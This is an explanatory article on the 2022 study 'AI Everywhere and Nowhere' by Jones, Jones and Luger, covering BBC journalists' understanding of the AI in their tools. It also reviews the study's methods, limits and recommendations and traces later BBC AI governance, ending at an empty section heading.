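# "AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'": Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger on whether BBC journalists understand the AI they use

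## What is the AI intelligibility problem in public service journalism?

The AI intelligibility problem is the difficulty journalists have in understanding the artificial intelligence (AI) in their tools well enough to use it, question it or refuse it on professional grounds. Jones, Jones and Luger (2022), in *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, described the problem at the BBC, Britain's largest public service broadcaster. They drew on documents and interviews with fourteen journalists, and argued that AI was being used in more and more of the BBC's news production while its journalists filled the gaps in their knowledge of it with guesswork and imagination.

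Public service media (PSM) are broadcasters and publishers with a public remit and usually public funding. Jones, Jones and Luger think the intelligibility problem is most serious in these organisations. They use "AI" broadly, for systems that draw on large amounts of data to imitate parts of human intelligence. In a newsroom, that includes software that transcribes interviews, translates reports or picks the next story for a reader. Newsroom AI mostly meant software of this kind when *Digital Journalism* published the article on 26 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

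Two of the three authors worked for the BBC, which gave them both access to the organisation they were studying and a stake in it. Bronwyn Jones combined research at the University of Edinburgh with part-time work as a BBC journalist. Design Informatics' profile *Bronwyn Jones* lists a doctorate in journalism and technology and fifteen years of reporting in English, French and Italian. Rhianne Jones led work on responsible innovation in BBC Research & Development, the corporation's technology arm. Ewa Luger is an Edinburgh academic.

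The work grew out of Intelligible Cloud and Edge AI (ICE-AI), a project that ran from September 2019 to May 2022 with the BBC as partner. PETRAS, a British research centre for the security of internet-connected devices, supported the project. According to the University of Edinburgh, its researchers spent two years embedded among the BBC's editorial, product and policy teams. In the project's poster, *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI)*, Luger and Jones named intelligibility as a main barrier to adopting AI at four levels: the system, the individual, the profession or organisation, and society.

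### Intelligibility and its neighbours

In ordinary English a thing is intelligible if someone can understand it. "Power Asymmetries in Public Service Journalism", a follow-up chapter by Jones, Jones and Luger in *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism* (edited by D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues, 2025), defines intelligibility more narrowly as "comprehension that enables intentional action". Knowledge that leaves a person no better able to act does not count. Intelligibility in this sense depends on both the system and the person, so the same software can be intelligible to a data scientist but opaque to a reporter.

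Transparency means only disclosing information about a system, whether or not the recipient can make sense of it. Explainability is how far someone can explain a system's outputs to a particular person. In *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, a study of how the BBC applies its AI principles, Cools (2025) makes much the same distinction, treating transparency as disclosure and explainability as communication between an explainer and a recipient.

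AI literacy is the knowledge and judgement a person needs to use, question and report on AI responsibly. In *Imagination, algorithms and news*, Deuze and Beckett (2022) describe it as "not simply knowing about AI, but also understanding and appreciating its normative dimension", and they include the ability to find responsible, creative and efficient ways to apply the technology. This is very close to intelligibility, and the chapter does not separate the two. One way to distinguish them is that a person carries literacy from tool to tool, while intelligibility depends on both the person and the particular tool.

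Suppose a reporter uses an automatic tool to transcribe a recorded interview about a planning dispute. The interviewee accuses a developer called Kerr of bribery, but the tool transcribes the name as "Carr", which is the name of a local builder.

The newsroom's intranet has a page that names the tool's supplier, describes the recordings used to train the system, and explains that the tool uses machine learning, meaning software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This information makes the tool more transparent, but even if it is all accurate, it gives the reporter no reason to doubt "Carr".

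Now suppose the tool underlines the name, offers "Kerr" as an alternative, links both to the relevant moment in the audio and notes that they sound alike. This is explainability, because the reporter can see why the tool produced this output.

She may also know, before she opens the tool, that such systems produce likely words, that the likely word is often wrong for names, and that a wrong name reads as fluently as a right one. She may know not to send a confidential source's voice to an outside company's server. This knowledge is AI literacy, and it would protect her even if the tool underlined nothing.

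The tool is intelligible to her if she can act deliberately on the risk with this story and this deadline, by replaying the audio at every name, ringing the interviewee, or typing up the accusation by hand. Even a good intranet page does not make the tool intelligible to her if all she can do is trust or distrust the whole transcript. Jones, Jones and Luger treat transparency as a precondition for intelligibility, and they add that information does little good if the people it concerns cannot understand it.

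### Why journalists need to understand AI

According to the chapter, journalists and their employers need to understand AI so they can design or buy it in line with journalistic principles, use it well in their own work, and report on it critically for the public.

These call for different kinds of knowledge. Whoever chooses the transcription supplier has to know where the recordings go and what the contract lets the newsroom inspect. The reporter who uses the software has to know how reliably it transcribes names. A correspondent covering a council that uses similar software on housing benefit calls has to find out whose calls it gets wrong and what happens to those people, and can do that without using the software.

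Jones and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 article that poor understanding could limit journalists' ability to use AI responsibly, question its outputs or reshape it, and could hinder their coverage of AI in society. In *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, the editorial to the special issue that carried the article, Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022) write that when individual journalists misuse a tool or leave it unused, the harm can extend to the reputation and legitimacy of journalism as an institution.

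Outside a few specialist outlets, coverage of AI was relatively uncritical and led by industry, according to PETRAS's *AI & Journalism* (2022), a briefing note from the ICE-AI project. The note links this to journalists' low understanding of AI, commercial secrecy and heavy public relations.

### What makes AI hard to understand

The chapter also names three main sources of unintelligibility, the first of which is the term "AI" itself. It means different things in different disciplines and decades, and advertising and media hype make its meaning even less clear. According to the chapter, most journalists' idea of AI mixes film robots with voice assistants and search engines. Even researchers disagree about what counts as AI. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, prefers more specific terms where it can find them. Its *AI Literacy & Communication* points out that journalism has been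 adopting forms of automation for more than fifty years, most of that time without calling it AI. So when an editor asks the newsroom "do you use AI?", each person understands the question slightly differently.

Other words used to discuss AI also mean different things to different professions. Helberger and colleagues give the example of "fairness", which journalists tend to understand as impartial and truthful reporting, computer scientists as the removal of bias and discrimination, and lawyers as a just distribution or an honest transaction. All three groups could agree to make a system fair while intending to do different things.

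AI is also hidden inside other tools. Interface designers aim for ease of use, so the reporter sees a button marked "transcribe" but not the speech recognition, language processing and rented computing behind it. PETRAS's briefing adds that even a careful observer cannot always tell which newsroom systems contain AI and which run on ordinary mathematics. This makes it hard for journalists to think about AI's part in their job and for the organisation to list where AI is in use. The chapter notes that the list keeps changing, because Microsoft and Google have been building generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) into the office software that newsrooms already have.

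Some AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but not their workings. Jones, Jones and Luger distinguish several ways this can happen. A company may keep its model and data secret. At the BBC, Cools heard of a large technology firm that did not want to disclose how a tool it supplied worked. The model may also be impossible to trace fully, as with deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI. Their engineers know the components and the training process but cannot say precisely how a given output came about. Or the observer may lack the technical background to follow an explanation that would satisfy a specialist.

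Each of these sources of difficulty calls for a different remedy. A tougher contract can overcome a supplier's secrecy, but it doesn't help with a network that its own builders cannot follow, and a reporter who cannot read the technical documents gains little from access to them. Jones, Jones and Luger do not try to measure how much of the difficulty comes from each source. They describe the chapter as largely conceptual. It draws on three years of research at the BBC but does not cite interview data directly.

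### Why public service media have more at stake

Jones, Jones and Luger single out public service media (PSM) mostly because of these organisations' obligations to the public. Taxpayers or licence-fee payers usually fund them, and the public holds them to high standards of accountability. Their legitimacy depends on the audience's belief that the news is accurate, fair and impartial, and on principles such as independence from outside interests and universality (the duty to serve everyone). Their editors must be able to explain why a story ran as it did, and saying that software chose it is a poor answer to a complaint.

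Most of the tools come from companies with aims other than public service. Few public broadcasters can afford to build their own systems at scale, and even the BBC depends heavily on outside suppliers. If AI takes over part of a decision and nobody reassigns responsibility for it, journalists may have to answer for an outcome they had little power to change. The chapter mentions "libel by algorithm" as one legal form this could take. The Kerr and Carr example would be a small case of it.

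Jones, Jones and Luger studied the BBC and no commercial newsroom, so their work does not show that journalists at public broadcasters understand AI less well than journalists elsewhere. In the chapter they also say that the challenges are more pronounced for smaller newsrooms and those in the Global South, and that large organisations such as the BBC have more freedom to make their own decisions. So "particularly acute", their phrase for PSM in 2022, is best read as a claim about consequences. A public broadcaster may understand a tool as poorly as a commercial website does, but it is more accountable for the results.

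### How much could better software explanations fix?

Jones and colleagues recast the problem as sociocultural "rather than solely technical". They do not deny that engineers can help, and on the ICE-AI poster Luger and Jones likewise called for social interventions alongside technical ones. The claim still needs support, because most of the social interventions would be unnecessary if a better-designed tool could make its workings clear to any journalist who opened it.

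Part of the problem looks fixable by changing what the reporter sees on screen. A label can show her that a feature uses AI. Underlining the name, offering an alternative and linking to the audio would address the confusion between Kerr and Carr when she needs help, and would cost less than a training course.

But explanations have a disappointing record. *Explainability for experts* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2021) looked at systems that support expert decisions in fields from healthcare to journalism. Jones, Jones and Luger all worked on this paper too, so it is not an independent check on their 2022 article. As summarised in PETRAS's *New Publication about Making Algorithms More Explainable*, it argues that existing explanations lack usability and mostly do not work when people have real decisions to make. Some do harm, because they can encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting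 a suggestion because a machine produced it, and erode the expert's own skill. In transcription, for example, a reassuring "97% confident" beside the wrong name could be worse than no explanation.

Simkute and colleagues propose fitting explanations to the way experts decide, based on the person's expertise, the stakes and the time available. A reporter with five minutes before a bulletin can take in little more than an underlined word. The same reporter checking a bribery allegation over a week would want every candidate name and the audio for each. A trainee might need to be told that Carr is a local builder, which an experienced reporter would already know. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) takes a similar approach to explainable AI (XAI) and has designers start by asking who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it.

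All of this work is still on the interface, and one of its main proponents came to think that was the wrong place to begin. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis that Luger and Rhianne Jones helped to supervise, Simkute (2024) argues that experts first need training, support when a tool arrives, and continuing contact with its developers, and that explanations should build on these. The evidence comes from a study of scientists and software developers, and the journalism examples are speculative scenarios, so the thesis applies to newsrooms only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, though, because a reporter who has never met the transcription tool's developers has nobody to tell about Kerr.

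Software explanations cannot solve other parts of the problem. A supplier that keeps its model secret also decides what the explanation leaves out, which is why Helberger and colleagues want researchers to ask "Why is the box black and in whose interest is that". A pop-up also cannot settle whether a newsroom should use AI for a given job, or who is responsible for mistakes. Of the four levels on the ICE-AI poster, a better explanation changes the system and helps the individual, but has much less effect on the profession or society.

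The strongest support for the sociocultural reading is the point in PETRAS's briefing that AI systems carry value judgements in their data, their rules and the goals that engineers set for them. A news organisation that wants a system to reflect its own values has to state those values, choose measurable proxies for them, and keep reviewing the results as the system changes. For example, developers commonly score transcription tools by the share of words they get wrong, so "Carr" for "Kerr" counts the same as a missing "the", even though an editor would see a possible libel. Engineers could take special care over names when building a tool, but somebody in the newsroom has to know enough to ask for this.

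## What did the study find at the BBC?

Jones, Jones and Luger used documents to work out where the BBC was producing news with AI, and interviewed fourteen journalists to learn what staff made of it. Their central finding is the gap between what the documents showed and what the journalists said, so its strength depends on both sources.

### How the study worked

In their chapter for D'Arma and colleagues, the three authors describe the interviews as semi-structured: the interviewer brings a list of topics but follows up whatever the journalist raises. They asked the journalists what they understood by AI and how they felt about it. They also list observation among their methods, along with documents on AI at the BBC and in the wider news industry. The University of Edinburgh gave the research ethical approval.

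The interviews probably took place between 2020 and the first half of 2022. The authors date their BBC research from 2020, and the project poster by Luger and Jones listed the article as forthcoming by mid-2022.

Jones, Jones and Luger describe the fourteen interviewees only as journalists. According to the chapter, only a limited number of BBC journalists had computational training or worked closely with technologists, and awareness of AI varied widely across the newsroom. BBC News Labs, an innovation unit set up in 2012, puts journalists in the same team as software engineers, so a journalist there would probably know far more about AI than a producer on a local radio programme. The findings could be quite different depending on how many of the fourteen had this kind of training or contact with technologists.

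### Where the BBC was using AI

On their poster, Luger and Jones report that the use of AI in news production was growing rapidly and centred on machine learning and natural language processing (software that works with human language). Anis Rahman, who wrote a chapter on AI in public media for D'Arma and colleagues, cites the 2022 article for the names of some tools. BBC News had its own software for transcription, translation and voice services, and it also used outside products. Dataminr scans social media and other public sources for signs of breaking news, and Chartbeat shows editors how many people are reading a story at that moment. CrowdTangle tracked how posts spread on social media until its owner, Meta, shut it down. Rahman adds that intranet bots helped BBC journalists with research, queries and routine scheduling.

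The table groups these tools by the stage of work they fit best, next to the uses of AI that PETRAS found across the news industry in March 2022.

| Stage | At the BBC, according to Rahman | Across the industry, according to PETRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Dataminr, CrowdTangle, transcription, intranet bots | Spotting breaking news, searching scanned documents, finding patterns in data |
| Production | Translation, voice services | Writing finance and sports stories from data, suggesting headlines, checking facts |
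| Distribution | Chartbeat | Recommending stories, moderating comments, testing headlines and images |

The BBC column is short, and Rahman acknowledges relying on secondary materials. He cites the 2022 article for the in-house software and the outside products but not for the intranet bots, which may come from another source. PETRAS adds a BBC research project on "object-based media", which aimed to let software edit the same news differently for different people. The BBC may therefore have had tools that the column doesn't list.

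Several of the tools do not look like AI. Rahman, following the media researcher Felix Simon, separates direct use of AI, such as running a recording through speech recognition, from indirect use, where a product isn't AI but needs AI to work. Rahman counts audience analytics and cloud storage as indirect use. A reporter who checks Chartbeat or saves a file to the cloud may therefore be relying on AI without seeing any sign of it.

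### What "everywhere and nowhere" means

According to the chapter, the journalists speculated that AI was all around them but could not identify examples of it in their tools or in the newsroom's technology. Jones and Jones (2024), in *Making news work*, a conference paper on their BBC research, explain "everywhere and nowhere", the phrase in the article's title, as "an invisible and inscrutable presence within core digital infrastructures".

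Journalists who guessed that AI was "everywhere" were roughly right, since the document analysis found it becoming pervasive in BBC news production. But they lacked knowledge of particular cases, and a general sense that AI was around them wasn't enough to work out which tool to check or what to check it for.

The journalists filled that gap with guesswork. The chapter describes a mixture of film robots and everyday products in their minds, but it cites both the 2022 article and earlier work by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal for this, so it is hard to tell how many of the fourteen actually talked about robots.

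Jones and Jones call such pictures "imaginaries", meaning shared ideas of what a technology is and what it will bring. They found that the journalists' views varied and were often ambivalent. Many expected AI to make work more efficient, be objective, and take over repetitive tasks so that reporters had more time for creative or investigative work. They also feared that it would make them redundant, introduce errors and bias, or lack empathy and a sense of context. The paper covers a wider project, so these views may come from workshops as well as the fourteen interviews.

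Some of these expectations conflict, since a system that introduces bias is not objective. Each could be true of a different system, but a journalist thinking about AI in general can't tell which applies to the tool she is using. Jones, Jones and Luger also observe that many of the views repeated existing narratives about AI. One would expect this of people who had heard a lot about AI but had rarely had anyone point it out to them.

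Some journalists lacked confidence and felt they had no say over AI, though they wanted to understand it and what it meant for their profession. The Journalist's Resource article *AI in the newsroom*, which covers the researchers' later work, quotes their conclusion that most journalists encounter AI as "users" of ready-made tools and end up as "observers" of its progress through the industry. The researchers attribute this partly to how invisible and abstract AI seemed to the journalists.

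An interview study in the Netherlands by de Haan and colleagues found similar things at about the same time. According to a summary by Helberger and colleagues, Dutch newsroom professionals were often unaware that they were using algorithmic tools, and those who noticed AI's effect on their work tended to describe it as a fairly autonomous force. The BBC's size or peculiar structure is therefore unlikely to fully explain the BBC findings.

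### From guesswork to harm

Jones, Jones and Luger observed the gap in understanding, but they inferred the harms they warned of. They say the gap "could" harm how journalists use, question, shape and cover AI.

The worry about shaping AI has the most evidence. According to the chapter, most editorial staff had little involvement in developing technology, and the BBC did not regularly include them in discussions of new tools. Technologists at the BBC, in turn, complained that they built tools journalists often did not use. The BBC had working groups, forums and mailing lists on AI, but few practising journalists or editors took part.

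It is less clear that poor understanding kept journalists out of discussions. They may stay out because they feel they know too little, as Jones, Jones and Luger suggest. But they may also know too little because nobody invited them, or because a news rota leaves no time for a working group. If the rota is the main obstacle, a course on machine learning would do little to bring them in.

Jones, Jones and Luger have less evidence about using AI and questioning its outputs. They report no count of mistakes that journalists made because they misunderstood a tool, and a journalist can be careful without understanding one. A reporter who knows nothing about speech recognition may still catch "Carr" because her editor makes everyone check names in a serious allegation. Newsrooms' routines for catching errors long predate AI, but they work on a machine's errors too if the error appears in the copy.

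Some AI errors leave nothing for a journalist to check. If Dataminr fails to flag a fire in a town where few people post online, the newsroom doesn't know there is a story. An editor would suspect the gap only if they knew that the alerts depend on what people post. So the case for understanding AI seems strongest for tools that select or rank material, and weaker for those whose output a journalist reads line by line. Jones, Jones and Luger do not draw this distinction.

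There is even less support for the effect on news coverage, because the researchers studied journalists' understanding of AI and not the BBC's output on it. They argue in the chapter that reporters who do not "see" AI in the institutions around them may miss its part in people's lives and struggle to see past industry hype. They also expect such reporters to be worse at algorithmic accountability reporting, in which journalists investigate an algorithm's power, mistakes and biases. This is plausible, but a specialist correspondent who has spent months on a council's benefits software may understand it very well without knowing what is inside Chartbeat. To test the claim, someone would have to compare what journalists know with what they publish.

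### How much can fourteen interviews show?

Fourteen interviews are enough to show that a problem exists and what form it takes. If several experienced journalists say that AI is all around them but cannot name an example, at least some BBC staff have this problem. An interviewer can then ask them what they imagine instead, whereas a questionnaire offers only the answers its designer thought of.

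We cannot tell from fourteen journalists how common the problem is. Suppose, as an invented example, that they were a random sample and ten of them could not name an AI tool. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to about 92% of all BBC journalists, or from a large minority to nearly everyone. Without random selection, even that range would mean little.

Surveys are better than interviews for counting, but they also depend on journalists recognising AI. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 60% of UK journalists report some integration of AI in their newsroom, mostly "limited". If many of them are as unsure as the BBC interviewees were, the true level of integration could be higher than reported, or lower if they assume that AI is in everything.

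The interviews have a similar weakness. A journalist who has never thought about where her tools use AI will start guessing when a researcher asks, so the question may prompt some of the guesswork. On an ordinary day, she may not think about AI at all. This doesn't mean she understands the tools any better, but it makes "nowhere" a better description of her working day than "everywhere".

Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones have been open about their BBC jobs. They call themselves "embedded practitioner-researchers" and argue for research by people with "skin in the game". As insiders, they could talk to colleagues who might not have spoken freely to a stranger, and they knew the work well enough to notice when a general remark about AI did not fit the tool being used.

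The BBC employees who worked on the study did not go easy on the BBC, at least in their main finding, which is unflattering to the corporation. A subtler risk of bias comes from their project, ICE-AI. Luger and Jones say it was set up because AI's complexity and opacity make it hard to understand, and that its purpose is to design interventions for the news industry. So the researchers expected an intelligibility problem from the start. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to want the same result from someone with less invested in it. Cools, at the University of Amsterdam, provides only partial confirmation. His 22 interviews at the BBC in 2023 revealed a gap between the corporation's principles on transparency and explainability and its practice, but he interviewed experts and did not test what ordinary reporters understood.

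The BBC is also an unusual place to study. It reached about 447 million people a week in 2023 and has its own research department. The study doesn't show whether journalists in smaller newsrooms understand their AI better or worse. They have less money for training and fewer engineers to ask, but they may also have fewer systems to understand. A reporter on a four-person website who chose the transcription app and pays for it each month knows that it is there, whereas at the BBC someone in another building may have chosen it years ago.

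The interviews probably took place at least six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most newsroom AI worked in the background. Awareness changed very quickly after the release. According to The Journalist's Resource, attendance at the Associated Press's webinars on AI for local newsrooms went from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,500 almost overnight. BBC journalists who cannot name a single example of AI must now be rare.

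Someone who can name ChatGPT may still understand little about it. Jones, Jones and Luger continued their research at the BBC until 2023. In the chapter, they write that journalists' difficulty in engaging deliberately with AI was particularly clear after ChatGPT came out, when few people yet knew the limits of such models. The "nowhere" in their title probably now fits chatbots less well than it fits the AI inside analytics dashboards and office software, which is no easier to see than it was in 2022.

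## What did the authors recommend, and what has been done at the BBC since?

In the 2022 article, Jones and colleagues recommended that public service media develop strategies for AI intelligibility and literacy at the individual, organisational and community levels. Their later chapter for D'Arma and colleagues gives more detail on what a broadcaster could do. It groups the measures under understanding, collaboration and governance, but most fit one of the original levels fairly well.

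### From three levels to particular measures

For individuals, the most concrete proposal is to show journalists where AI is used in the tools they already have. Newsrooms usually only train staff to operate a new system. Jones, Jones and Luger accept that this is useful but think it treats journalists only as "users" and teaches them little about how the technology is changing their profession. They suggest explainers, case studies from news, and workshops that analyse high-risk uses. They also want editorial and technical staff to share a vocabulary, which a newsroom could build by writing a glossary and pairing people from the two groups.

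Another proposal is the "super-user", a colleague in each newsroom whom others can ask about AI. Journalists would get time off the rota to learn and pass on what they know. This would help the organisation too. One reporter who finds "Carr" instead of "Kerr" may blame a bad recording, but a super-user who hears the same complaint from six reporters can take it to the developers.

Jones, Jones and Luger recommend that broadcasters log and assess their uses of AI in editorial work, identify those that need closer oversight, and decide who is responsible for each. A log entry for the transcription tool might record the supplier, where the audio goes and who checks names before publication. They add that an auditor, a reporter and an audience member would each need a different version of this information.

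"Community" could mean a group of colleagues or public service media as a whole, and the chapter proposes measures for both. Within a broadcaster, it suggests lasting groups in which journalists work on AI with engineers, lawyers and policy staff. Across the sector, it recommends that comparatively rich organisations such as the BBC set standards and share resources with others.

These groups would also design tools together. One method is consequence scanning, where a team lists the intended and unintended effects of a product before building it. Another is to show journalists an unfinished prototype and let them argue about what they would accept. Jones, Jones and Luger want journalists to be able to reject a tool or have it withdrawn. This matters because a newsroom that consults its journalists only on how to introduce a tool has already decided to use it.

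The chapter does not rank these measures or estimate their cost, so an editor who can afford only one or two will have to work out which to choose. A glossary might take a few afternoons, but regular time off the rota means paying someone else to cover the shift.

### The intelligibility–agency problem

The chapter's title refers to an "intelligibility–agency problem". The argument is that people who do not understand AI have little agency over it, where agency means the ability to choose between possible actions on practical and ethical grounds, including refusing a tool. For instance, a broadcaster that doesn't know where its recordings go cannot bargain over what the supplier does with them.

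Some ways of controlling AI don't require journalists to understand it. In autumn 2023, according to Cools, the BBC told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT for work until further notice. A reporter could obey that rule without knowing anything about language models. But a ban stops good uses along with bad ones, and it is hard to apply to AI that nobody has noticed inside other software. Jones, Jones and Luger have in mind more selective control, where a journalist uses a tool for one job and refuses it for another, and that requires understanding the tool.

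Journalists also need more than an understanding of AI. Jones, Jones and Luger describe an imbalance of power between journalists and AI systems, and another between public broadcasters and technology companies. Training can help with the first but does much less about the second. Many suppliers withhold the information a customer would need to audit a model, and they can change the model, the price or the terms of access when they like. A reporter may learn which names a transcription tool gets wrong, and an update can then make that knowledge out of date.

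The chapter treats detailed knowledge of how AI is changing news work as a requirement for negotiating with the large technology companies, though it does not claim that better governance would end their dominance. That knowledge does seem necessary, but a well-informed customer with only one possible supplier still has little bargaining power. To get better terms, the BBC also needs to be able to switch to another supplier, build the tool itself or do without it.

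### Workshops, scenarios and a risk review

The researchers were trying out some of these ideas before the article appeared. Luger and Jones described institutional readiness as low on the ICE-AI poster, and suggested workshops with prototypes, consequence scanning and speculative design to build resilience. Speculative design makes an imagined but plausible future concrete enough to discuss, often with a mock-up of something that does not yet exist.

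A follow-on project called PubVIA ran from October 2022 to March 2023. Luger, Elsden and Jones wrote in *Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA)* that the team would hold six workshops for technologists and journalists to discuss future scenarios, help the BBC's policy and strategy teams with guidelines, and work with its design teams on educational material. The project started eight weeks before *Digital Journalism* published the article, so it was less a response to the recommendations than part of the same programme of work.

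The chapter reports nine workshops across the authors' BBC research, each lasting one to two hours. In three, groups of six to ten BBC journalists explored the ethical and professional implications of present and future uses of AI in news. In the other six, people from industry and universities together discussed topics such as labour, law, inequality and generative AI. The chapter does not specify which workshops were part of PubVIA.

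Jones and Jones describe designing plausible futures and visual artefacts with participants, then using them to question particular applications. For example, a group might look at a mock-up of a transcription tool that also writes the story, and decide who would answer a complaint from Kerr. This gives people who cannot name the AI in their own software something specific to discuss, but discussing an imaginary tool may teach them little about the software they already use.

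Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones wrote *Futures Thinking with Journalists* (2023), a 32-page resource pack for researchers and innovators in the news industry who want to run futures-thinking exercises themselves. The University of Edinburgh lists it among PubVIA's outputs.

Another output was *Generative AI & Journalism* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2023), a short review of the risks of generative AI. It came out in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and was written for journalists and newsroom leaders. The review draws on existing research, expert workshops with BBC staff, and interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists. It sorts the risks into editorial, legal and societal ones.

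Their examples show how generative AI changes checking. Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, tried using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write fact boxes. It found that the boxes contained made-up numbers and wrongly connected facts, and that sub-editing them took longer than producing them by hand. Sub-editors are used to human mistakes and rely on the reporter to know where a claim came from. If the claim came from a chatbot that cannot give its sources, the reporter may not know either.

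The review also warns that journalists who understand generative AI poorly may rely on it too much, or distrust it so much that they miss safe and helpful uses. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, journalists who used ChatGPT were responsible for the accuracy of its output. This is an example of the intelligibility–agency problem, because the newsroom would have to answer for an error while OpenAI kept the information that might explain it.

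GPT-3's mistakes are a poor guide to how often models make things up in 2026. The concerns about sources and contracts are less dated because they depend less on how capable the model is. The review also deliberately leaves out benefits, so an editor could not use it alone to decide whether a tool was worth having. A later report by Galanos and Jones (2024), in *Generative AI & Journalism*, used interviews and a survey of experts to describe the risks more fully. The experts' answers suggested that generative AI was worsening many of journalism's older problems, including those with its business model.

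### Did the workshops change anything?

Bronwyn Jones and her colleagues reflected on their BBC work in "Action research at the BBC", published in *Journalism* in January 2025. Action researchers try to change the setting they study, working with the people there. The Journalist's Resource reports that the researchers put much of their effort into what they call translational work, explaining unfamiliar ideas in language journalists already used. Jones told the site that the BBC valued this as long as it was quick and accessible. The researchers also needed the support of newsroom leaders, because reporters could take part only if someone released them from their usual duties.

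The main change the chapter reports is in how much influence journalists thought they had. The authors say participants changed their minds about whether they could affect newsroom technology only when they met with a purpose and had the time and space to discuss it. In the workshops they used their professional knowledge to raise concerns, identify risks and suggest other uses for AI.

The evidence for this is the researchers' own observations of sessions they had helped to design. The chapter reports no before-and-after scores, comparison group, later follow-up or count of how many people changed their minds. The three workshops for journalists had between 18 and 30 places in total, and those who found time to attend may well have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

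Feeling able to influence a tool is also different from influencing it. The chapter does not mention stronger evidence, such as a feature that developers changed after a workshop, a purchase that the BBC cancelled, or a reporter who began replaying the audio at every name.

The workshops also don't establish why so few journalists had joined the BBC's discussions of AI. They gave participants an invitation, free time and new knowledge all at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

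### Who is responsible for explaining AI?

One of the chapter's recommendations is clear responsibility, which Cools found the BBC lacked in late 2023. He spent a research placement with the Responsible Innovation team in BBC Research & Development, held 22 interviews of 45 to 75 minutes between September and December, and ran a workshop with six participants. Most of the discussion concerned recommender systems, which choose what to suggest to users of services such as iPlayer, the BBC's streaming site.

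The interviewees agreed that transparency and explainability mattered, but they differed on what these required. Editorial staff worried about whether recommendations fitted BBC values. One editorial lead recalled a system that suggested a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. Data scientists focused more on understanding and improving their algorithms, designers on what users would see, and lawyers on compliance.

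Interviewees gave different answers about who was in charge. One suggested the Editorial Policy team, four pointed to a group called Responsible AI, and the legal department was also suggested. One person had no idea, and another said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". Explainability also tended to come up late. An interviewee who worked on responsible AI said that some colleagues had not thought about it until they had a prototype.

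The case of the liposuction programme shows why this matters. Editorial Policy could say the pairing was unacceptable, and data scientists could change the system, but neither could do the other's job. Unless someone is responsible for bringing them together, each may reasonably assume the other is dealing with the problem.

Some interviewees also thought that the BBC put more effort into explaining AI to its audience than to its own staff. One, an editorial lead, said that people had too little time for internal communication about AI, and that understanding the limitations of a product such as Microsoft's Copilot was a bigger problem than using it. Jones, Jones and Luger had found something similar among journalists.

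Cools's study is not wholly independent of theirs. Rhianne Jones worked in the department that hosted him, and he thanks both her and Bronwyn Jones for feedback on the draft. His sample also leans towards specialists. By job title, it included six designers and five data scientists but only three editorial leads.

The BBC already had a few ways to keep track of decisions. Teams working on BBC Sounds, its audio service, filled in "decision logs" so that data scientists and editorial staff could agree on what a feature should do. In January 2024 the BBC introduced a wider governance framework, with working groups and committees to review particular uses of AI. Interviewees expected the framework to clarify responsibilities and bring a questionnaire and mandatory training. Cools suggests that other media organisations could use it as a model. That may be premature, because his interviews ended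 the month before the framework began, so staff could not yet say how well it worked.

### The BBC's rules, training and tools

The BBC wrote its Machine Learning Engine Principles in 2019, before the 2022 article, and published them in 2021. In October 2023 it added three principles for generative AI: to act in the public's best interests, to put talent and creativity first, and to be open and transparent. According to the chapter, the BBC had a full AI policy and guidance by early 2024, along with new posts such as a manager for responsible data and AI.

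The BBC's *Guidance* (2025), updated in June of that year, requires any AI that staff use to create, present or distribute content to comply with the BBC's Editorial Guidelines and values. This applies to older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. In *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the BBC tells the public how it is using AI and promises regular updates.

Reporters can apply the guidance only if they know that a tool contains AI. According to the chapter, BBC teams have tracked AI tools, including those from outside suppliers, and assessed their risks since 2022. This tracking resembles the log that Jones, Jones and Luger recommend. But they warn that auditing is difficult beyond the high-risk tools, partly because suppliers keep adding AI to existing software.

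The researchers may have influenced some of this, since two of them worked for the BBC while it was drawing up its policies and PubVIA was intended to inform guidelines. But the chapter says only that its authors "observed" governance maturing, and does not trace any policy to the article. The 2019 principles cannot have come from the article.

Research on this subject continues at the BBC, where Bronwyn Jones leads work on journalism and AI at the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures. According to the centre's *Building a public interest approach to AI in the news* (2025), it is exploring what public service media need to use AI in the public interest, and where research could make a difference.

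Less evidence is available about training. Speakers at *Making News*, a session in a 2022 series on AI, discussed how much journalists need to understand. Cools's interviewees expected compulsory training, which would go further, but he does not say what it would teach or how the BBC would check that staff had learned it. A course that covered only which tools the rules allow would leave out most of what Jones, Jones and Luger mean by literacy.

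Newsroom tools have meanwhile moved closer to writing the news. *Accuracy, trust, and style* (Cooper, 2025) describes a BBC team that is building a checker for the corporation's style guide. The team is also fine-tuning large language models, or training existing models further, to follow BBC editorial and style guidelines more closely. The BBC can choose the new training examples, which gives it some control that it would not have over a supplier's finished product. It may still know little about the original model's training data.

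The BBC described a more ambitious system in Broadcast, a British trade magazine. About 400 local journalists send copy to the BBC through a reporting service, but its staff have time to rewrite only about 10% of it. The BBC was therefore testing a model that would rewrite the copy as a BBC journalist would and pass it to a subeditor to check.

The protection a subeditor provides depends on what they know to look for. Suppose a local reporter writes that an interviewee accused Kerr of bribery, and the model shortens this to say that Kerr paid a bribe. The new sentence could be good BBC style, so a subeditor who reads only the rewritten version might pass it. A subeditor who knows that a model can drop an attribution would compare it with the original.

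## How have other researchers used and tested the argument?

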